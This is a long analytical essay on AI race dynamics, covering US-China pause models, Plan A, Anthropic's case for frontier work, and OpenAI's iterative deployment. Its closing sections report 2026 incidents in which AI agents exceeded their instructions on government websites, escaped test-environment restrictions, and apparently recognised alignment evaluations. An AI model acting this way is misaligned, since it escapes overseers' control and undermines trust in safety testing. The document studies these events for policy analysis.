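Their argument is strong against a secret crash programme to win military dominance. It is weaker against trying to keep a general technological lead, which they say does not require a race to superintelligence. Anthropic describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. The trust dilemma also depends on leaders believing that winning the race would itself be dangerous. A president whose advisers are confident they can control the system may see a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

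Another argument against racing is that the United States and China could both get most of what they want without it. In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if AI is as powerful as people fear, even a slow and careful transition would produce enough wealth to satisfy everyone. He adds that China has a reason to accept a deal because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That makes Chinese agreement more plausible, but it also means the United States would be giving up its lead.

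### Could a mutual pause hold?

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one because neither side falls behind. In Gan's model, the global risk is 27% if both countries pause for 12 months and 7% if they pause for 24. These figures again assume that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

Each country still has an incentive to cheat. Gan gives illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for mutual compliance, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 for an open race, which follows if the other side detects the cheating in time. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. A 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to about that of compliance (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5).

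Cheating becomes harder to detect in time as the pause goes on, because both sides keep installing chips and a country that cheats later can advance faster. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, so monitoring must become more intensive and expensive. In the main example, 18.9 months into the pause, the time the follower needs to catch up falls below about 6.9 months, and adequate monitoring would then cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

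Other assumptions change the date considerably:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so these dates aren't predictions of how long a treaty would last. But to judge how stable a pause is, negotiators need to know more than the size of the leader's lead. They also need to know how quickly a side that cheats could advance with the chips that exist at the time, and how long the other side would take to notice and respond.

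A higher perceived P(doom) doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain. The main example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If governments instead accept the model's own estimate of 80%, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible and can't deter cheating. As safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, the agreement becomes workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a risk of only 28%, the threat is credible at once, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries would pay for adequate monitoring only until month 0.1.

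Monitoring looks more feasible technically than politically. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could probably verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in data centres and use a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyse records without exposing secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a forbidden project from civilian activity and when the technology isn't yet integrated into the economy. A huge training run for superintelligence meets those conditions better than AI in general does, though it would meet them less well if developers could spread training across many small sites or do it with far fewer chips.

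### Plan A and its fallback

The most detailed proposal for a mutual slowdown is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They then pause while researchers use the AI they have to work on alignment, and move on to superintelligence in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

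The deal is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten describes the main steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by finding large data centres. The authors expect this to locate about 98.5% of them.
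3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit.

By one calculation, a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason not to make the slowdown much longer. Treaties also tend to break down. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. And as algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous system might eventually need so little hardware that nobody could find it.

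Plan A lets computing power keep growing during the pause, which creates the same problem as in Gan's model. Forethought, which is sympathetic to the plan overall, calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". It calculates from the plan's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase speeds up AI's improvement of AI about fivefold, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Algorithms that the countries had published but forbidden anyone to use would make the takeoff faster still.

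How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 30% chance of collapsing, and that the risk of catastrophe is 60% if it collapses and 5% if it holds. The overall risk is then 21.5%. Plan A would be a huge improvement for someone who puts the risk without a deal at 75%, but a serious mistake for someone who puts it at 10%.

As a fallback in the scenario, each country could destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept authorising them. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and cut off its chips, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the agreement.

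Forethought doubts that this would work. The victim might have only days to detect the violation and act, while the cheat could copy its models elsewhere and defend its data centres. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here discourage the victim from enforcing the treaty, because it would lose its own data centres in return. By then, both countries might have to destroy chip factories and robots that made up most of their economies, and a later president who took AI risk less seriously might well refuse.

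Forethought suggests freezing the number of chips at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable data centres once they were built. However, algorithms are easier to steal and use in secret, and the resulting systems may be harder to understand. Participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* considered a similar approach, and one guessed that tight limits on computing power could by themselves provide 15 to 30 more years. The AI Futures Project says Plan S, the indefinite halt, might be better than Plan A.

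Plan A would also give up much of the American lead. China would nearly catch up in computing power and gain access to published algorithms, so it would be more likely to win if the deal collapsed and neither side carried out the fallback. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. Someone who puts v close to 1 would need a larger reduction in takeover risk to accept that tradeoff.

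### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but the steps announced fall far short of Plan A. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China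 leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

An incident channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack, which would matter if an AI system escaped from one country's laboratory and broke into the other's networks. It would not reveal a secret training run. Detecting one would require both countries to declare their chips and admit each other's inspectors, and neither has announced that it will.

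## Why do people with high estimates work at companies building frontier AI?

Companies, like countries, can fear a less careful rival. That fear is a large part of why people who think AI could kill everyone help to build it. Hubinger still does so at Anthropic, and Coxon used to.

### The argument from marginal effect

The usual case for a safety-focused company at the frontier has three premises:

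1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk, because it can study the most capable models, set an example to rivals and influence governments.
3. That reduction is larger than the risk the company adds by speeding up the race.

None of these premises requires a low P(doom). Suppose the risk would be 40% without the company. Its safety work removes a tenth of that, and the extra speed then raises what remains by 5%, so the risk with the company is 0.40 × 0.9 × 1.05 = 37.8%. If the extra speed raises it by 15% instead, the risk is 41.4%. With a starting risk of 4%, the results would be 3.78% and 4.14%. Someone with the higher estimate should therefore think the company's effect is ten times as large, whether that effect is good (if the third premise is true) or harmful (if it is false).

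A safety researcher can reduce the risk of catastrophe even at a company that increases it overall. If the company adds one percentage point to that risk and her work removes 0.02 points, she does good by staying, unless she could remove more elsewhere. An engineer who makes the models more capable can't use this defence, because that work speeds up the development that makes the company harmful.

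### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of advanced AI for about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document on how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also said the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he saw was that someone else might build superintelligence anyway.

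He still thought Anthropic was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it, because a frontier company is well placed to publish alignment research on the strongest models, demonstrate alarming behaviour and push for the right regulations or pauses. But he warned that this comparison must account for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be doing safety research at other companies or advising governments, the company adds less than it appears to.

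Carlsmith thought his own work could be worthwhile even at a harmful company, so his decision didn't depend on whether Anthropic was one. One reader thought his post fully justified *not* working there and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith answers this kind of objection by arguing that a slowdown mainly gives people time to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work. He adds that people inside companies can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This is a reasonable defence of safety work at frontier companies in general, but it doesn't show that he chose the best job open to him, and he kept his reasoning about the alternatives private.

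### Amodei's two essays

The company's chief executive gives the fullest recent statement of its case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he says that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

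The first part of this is hard to dispute, since it means only that the conditional risks differ. The second part is a separate claim about how difficult alignment is. If the problem needs decades of research, a careful developer might cut the risk only from 60% to 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

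Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices attract staff and customers, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. He asks new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

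He admits that a leading company can do more to get others to improve, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, which, as Mowshowitz points out, weakens the case for leading. Suppose Anthropic in third place would cut the world's risk by 2 percentage points through its example and add 0.5 by speeding up the race, while in first place it would cut 3 and add 2. It would then reduce risk by 1.5 points in third place and by 1 point in first.

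By September 2026, Amodei had decided that investing in safety was no longer enough and that the whole industry had to slow down. In his first essay, he cited AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

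The November essay turns this into five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
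5. The government paces the frontier, for example by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

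### If every company reasons this way

Several companies can each be right that quitting the race on their own would make things worse, even though the risk would be lower if they all stopped together. Suppose three companies are racing and the risk is 30%. If one quits, the other two hire its staff, relax a little about safety and raise the risk to 31%. If all three stopped, the risk would be 15%. Under the argument from marginal effect, each company should continue, because its effect is measured with the others' conduct held fixed.

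Carlsmith considers a version of this objection that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. He replies that some competitors say they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. This is a good answer to a demand that one company stop alone, but it is not a reason to oppose an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith supports restrictions that would stop everyone from building superintelligence too early.

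Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, discusses this duty in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build such a technology on the grounds that you could do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". Amodei's proposals are an attempt to do that, and his critics mostly argue that he could do far more.

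A company's belief that it is careful may even make an agreement harder to reach. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, thinks the company has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because its reason for racing weakens as they look more trustworthy. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that hawkish views of OpenAI and China have hampered cooperation. If so, the first premise is partly self-fulfilling, since the others keep racing in part because Anthropic doesn't trust them to stop.

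Zarkesh's example of a missed signal is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories guard these figures closely and could use them as a shared measure for limiting progress. Zarkesh concedes that the losses are only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may favor this measure out of self-interest. Anthropic could find sound technical objections to it, and to almost any other mechanism, without being able to tell whether competition had prompted them.

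### Money and judgement

The second and third premises are judgements that people at the company make about themselves, and they have much to gain from judging favourably. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that the company had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The company may have had good reasons for each change, but they all made it easier to keep racing, which is what one would expect if competition were biasing its judgement.

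Shares in the company create the same problem for individuals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one participant argued that someone who helps evaluate Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by calling it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider as he learned more. Another Anthropic employee said the shares hardly affected their judgement, and that friends, status and a stable job were much stronger sources of bias. A third participant replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Even if the employee is right, the answer is not very reassuring, because giving up the shares would leave the stronger biases in place.

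Anthropic has also made sacrifices. Zarkesh, who now doubts that the company has been good for the world, gives it a lot of credit for giving outside evaluators access, delaying a training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

### Who gains from the proposed rules

A company that asks for regulation may be seeking a competitive advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf thinks Amodei means what he writes, but that his September proposals "all benefit Anthropic" because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Anthropic went public in November. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

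Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. An evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron.

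In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by proposing that the law require evaluators and let the government block dangerous models. His proposal doesn't solve the problem of pay and careers. A rule can help Anthropic and still make everyone safer, so the charge of self-interest doesn't settle whether the rules are good. But it is a reason to look closely at the details, particularly what the company would get in return.

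Those details caused trouble in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted in law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Those terms are much harder to explain as self-interest than the draft's. The position that Anthropic's lobbyists defend when Congress negotiates will be better evidence of what the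 company wants than either text.

### How much Anthropic has conceded

Anthropic has adopted a short version of Amodei's fourth principle as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

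*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the median delays these measures would cause to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
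| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates in both rows are very uncertain. The second also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect because other research continues in the meantime. It pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. So a delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

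In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude remain before AI escapes human control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, people gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. The actual gain would be smaller, since Anthropic can continue the same research with older models while it waits. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85 km/h.

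Gan's model gives a rough idea of what four weeks could be worth. A one-month pause at the start of takeoff would cut the leading laboratory's risk from 75% to about 72%. Three percentage points of catastrophe is an enormous amount of harm to prevent, so the wait is worth having, but it leaves nearly all of the danger in place. (The comparison flatters the 14-day rule, which slows capability research without stopping it.)

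Lifland welcomes the waiting period and supports the first three principles. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

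### Stopping alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should not wait for anyone else, because people who are on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. In October and November's debate, Scott Alexander, who wants a global pause, argued against making such demands of companies and their employees. He called the strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

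His argument, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), is that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. So in many of the futures where humanity survives, companies kept building AI and their staff took alignment seriously. Those futures become less likely if everyone who worries about alignment quits.

Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point and thinks extreme versions of the strategy could do harm. But he expects moderate versions to help even without a pause, and he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm obviously draw attention to the danger. The effect of quitting probably depends on the job. A capabilities researcher who leaves slows the company down and may give the public a credible warning. A safety researcher who leaves can give the same warning, but has to give up their safety work there.

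Deciding to stay leaves open when a company should change its mind. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview quoted in a comment under Carlsmith's post, said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could accomplish, and whether governments and rivals would take the announcement seriously or laugh and carry on. That test is sensible, but a company under commercial pressure can nearly always conclude that its rivals would carry on regardless.

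### Evidence that a safety-focused company lowers the risk

Anthropic's total effect on the risk will stay a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the past six years would have gone without it. CA23's (2026) critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese companies stronger models to copy, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Both claims could be right, and neither effect is quantified.

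Researchers could still test parts of the argument:

- **Example.** If the Race to the Top works, rivals should adopt costly practices soon after Anthropic does and without a law forcing them to. Interviews with the people who made those decisions would help show whether they were copying. Amodei's stories about recruits are weaker evidence, because applicants may praise a practice to show that they fit in, as Mowshowitz notes.
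- **Research.** Outsiders could apply Anthropic's published methods to other companies' models and measure whether those models misbehave less.
- **Conduct.** The company could hold back a profitable model on its evaluators' advice, or support a law that would cost it its lead. Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing such things when the price would cripple the business.
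- **Use of a lead.** The company could spend its lead on safety work, though CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which even the four-week delay in Lifland's estimate would use up.

How much Anthropic speeds up AI development is the hardest part to measure, but the six-week training delay offers a small test. If rivals slow down too, Anthropic's example has some influence. If they keep to their schedules, that supports the premise that others will build powerful AI anyway and weakens the claim that Anthropic can lead them to build it more carefully.

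## What does iterative deployment assume about how AI develops?

OpenAI has long argued that people learn to make AI safe by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and correcting the faults before the next model arrives. This argument would hold even if OpenAI had no rivals, whereas Anthropic's case for building frontier AI depends on what other companies would do if Anthropic didn't build it.

### OpenAI's argument from 2023 to 2026

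OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out this strategy in 2023. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The company noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan safety measures in advance. It would therefore release weaker systems first and learn from them, so that humanity would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". It also said a gradual transition would give the public time to adapt and governments time to regulate while the stakes were fairly low.

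OpenAI doubted that the gradual progress its strategy relied on would last. It thought that AI might speed up its own development, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably end quickly, in which case developers might have to slow down together at critical points. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

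In his reply, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. A company that decides for itself when a threat has become real can keep postponing the action it promised. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, but both times an AI agent had already escaped from a test environment.

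OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* based its case for iterative deployment on how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If so, developers could only practise for the jump, by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. By 2025, OpenAI saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Because developers could learn from each system how to make the next one safe, it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

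OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019, as an example of the old approach. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) came close to agreeing. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. If Brundage is right, a developer can withhold a model for a while and still be practicing iterative deployment.

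Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not mean iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy. He expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) predicted that within a few years, AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

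On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Developers would therefore need evidence of safety before they built a more capable model, whereas under the 2023 plan much of that evidence would have come from releasing the model. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

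### Five assumptions

Learning from releases prevents a catastrophe only if all of these are true:

1. Failures appear early. A weak model must already show the kind of fault that would be disastrous in a strong one. Developers can't learn to prevent skilled deception by studying a model that is incapable of it.
2. People survive the failures. The first serious accident must leave a society that can respond to it.
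3. Somebody notices. A fault teaches nothing if it happens where nobody is looking, or if the model hides it during tests.
4. Developers fix the fault before the next model arrives.
5. The fix still works on stronger models. A method that depends on people checking a model's work, for example, may fail once they can't follow it.

Whether failures come early, stay survivable and lead to lasting fixes depends mostly on continuity, which means capabilities and dangers grow in steps small enough for failures to give usable warning. Noticing faults and fixing them in time also depend on how fast people respond. None of these five assumptions is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI was cautious about whether fixes would last, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

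### Two people who both say 10%

Two imaginary people, Nadia and Tom, both see a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten frontier model releases. The worst accident involving today's models counts as 1 unit of harm, and 1,000 units is a catastrophe. All the figures are illustrative.

Nadia expects the worst accident to double in size with each release unless developers correct the cause. She puts the risk at only 10% because she thinks the growing accidents would probably make people act in time. Tom sees a 90% chance that the worst accident stays at 1 unit throughout and a 10% chance of a sudden thousandfold jump, equally likely at any of the ten releases.

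| Release | Harm Nadia expects if nobody acts | Harm Tom expects if the jump comes at release 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | |

Suppose governments stop development after any accident that exceeds 100 units until developers have fixed the cause. On Nadia's forecast, the first such accident comes at release 7, three releases before the catastrophe. If the rule works in nine out of ten cases where people would otherwise have carried on, her estimate of the risk falls from 10% to 1%. Tom's estimate stays at 10% because, on his forecast, the first accident to exceed the limit is the catastrophe itself.

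A good safety record doesn't lower Tom's estimate of the risk from the next model either. At the start, he thinks the next release has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. After five harmless releases, he thinks the next one has a chance of 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%. His estimate for all the remaining releases combined falls to 5.3%, but only because fewer are left.

Even Nadia's warning could come too late. Three releases take 18 months if a new model appears every six months, but only three months if one appears every month. If a fix takes a year, releases must be at least four months apart for it to be ready in time. And if harm grew tenfold with each release instead of doubling, a catastrophe would come only one release after an accident of 100 units.

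Nadia should support iterative deployment with a rule like this one, while Tom needs a way to recognise the dangerous model before anyone uses it. Raising both estimates to 40% wouldn't change this, because the rule would still remove nine-tenths of Nadia's risk and none of Tom's.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of catastrophe as a guide to policy, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Inventing a method takes much less time than putting it to use, because organisations must redesign their work, employees must learn new skills, and regulators must approve the riskiest applications. A model that performs well in a laboratory has no power over a hospital or an electricity grid until people give it some. If they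 are right, most accidents will affect one application at a time, and people will be able to respond as they did to earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to prevention. Prevention means stopping dangerous AI from existing or spreading, for instance by limiting who may build powerful models. They think such limits would be hard to enforce as the technology became cheaper, and would concentrate it in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone. Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Better computer security and incident reporting systems would help against a misaligned model as well as a criminal using an open one.

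OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes this as one of two schools of thought. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than any earlier technology. If that happens, OpenAI thinks typical regulation might not achieve much and several governments would have to coordinate closely. It favours building resilience in either case, and compares this to the growth of cybersecurity, which reduced the internet's dangers to a level society could live with.

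Altman and Pachocki give the example of cars, which seatbelts, crash testing and traffic laws made safe enough for wide use. People developed those protections over decades of crashes, none of which threatened society as a whole. Resilience can make more AI accidents survivable, and so give developers more chances to learn, but it can't help after an accident that leaves nobody able to recover.

Another reply is that slow adoption across the economy wouldn't slow the AI companies themselves. They use their own models immediately, without waiting for regulators, and the work they most want to automate is AI research. A dangerous capability could then emerge inside one company before the rest of the economy had adapted to the previous model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to slow even automated research. That is plausible for a system that has to run a hospital,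 but less so for one that writes software or breaks into computers, because it can practise on computers.

Critics also doubt that people will keep the control that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. Mowshowitz made this objection to OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that even if developers could keep AI systems as mere tools, competition would push companies to give them more autonomy and to remove any human supervisor who no longer contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled systems make costly mistakes, so businesses have their own reasons to supervise them. That incentive works for mistakes that quickly cost the business money, but it gives much less protection against a system that performs well for years while people gradually lose the ability to do without it.

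### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Several failures in 2026 were alarming but caused little damage, which fits Nadia's forecast better than Tom's. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the agents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information, though OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. But Tom expects small failures too, so they can't rule out a later jump.

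Many of the most worrying cases happened before release, while companies were training or testing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models grow more capable. Developers can therefore learn about some dangers without releasing a model, but keeping it in the laboratory no longer makes it safe.

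Companies noticed some AI escapes much faster than others. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its test environment and reached an outside service. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The same article describes a much slower discovery at Anthropic, which found three escapes by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Fast detection is therefore possible, but people can't rely on the victims of a failure to report it.

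Models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though it doesn't prove that the model would act differently elsewhere.

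Companies responded to the failures they found. OpenAI moved resources to safety during its pause after the July break-out, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its latest models and added controls at two layers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. A company that was only pretending to learn would probably not have taken such expensive measures.

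The fixes have to keep up with faster progress, though. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. If a fix still takes six months, models now improve about twice as much before it is ready. AI may speed up fixes too, but developers would need it to help with safety at least as much as with capabilities.

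The September escape is also evidence about whether fixes last. OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the agent still escaped. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones and decided to begin a new training run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the old one. Earlier safeguards may have limited the damage, but they hadn't removed the tendency to behave this way.

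### Does progress look continuous?

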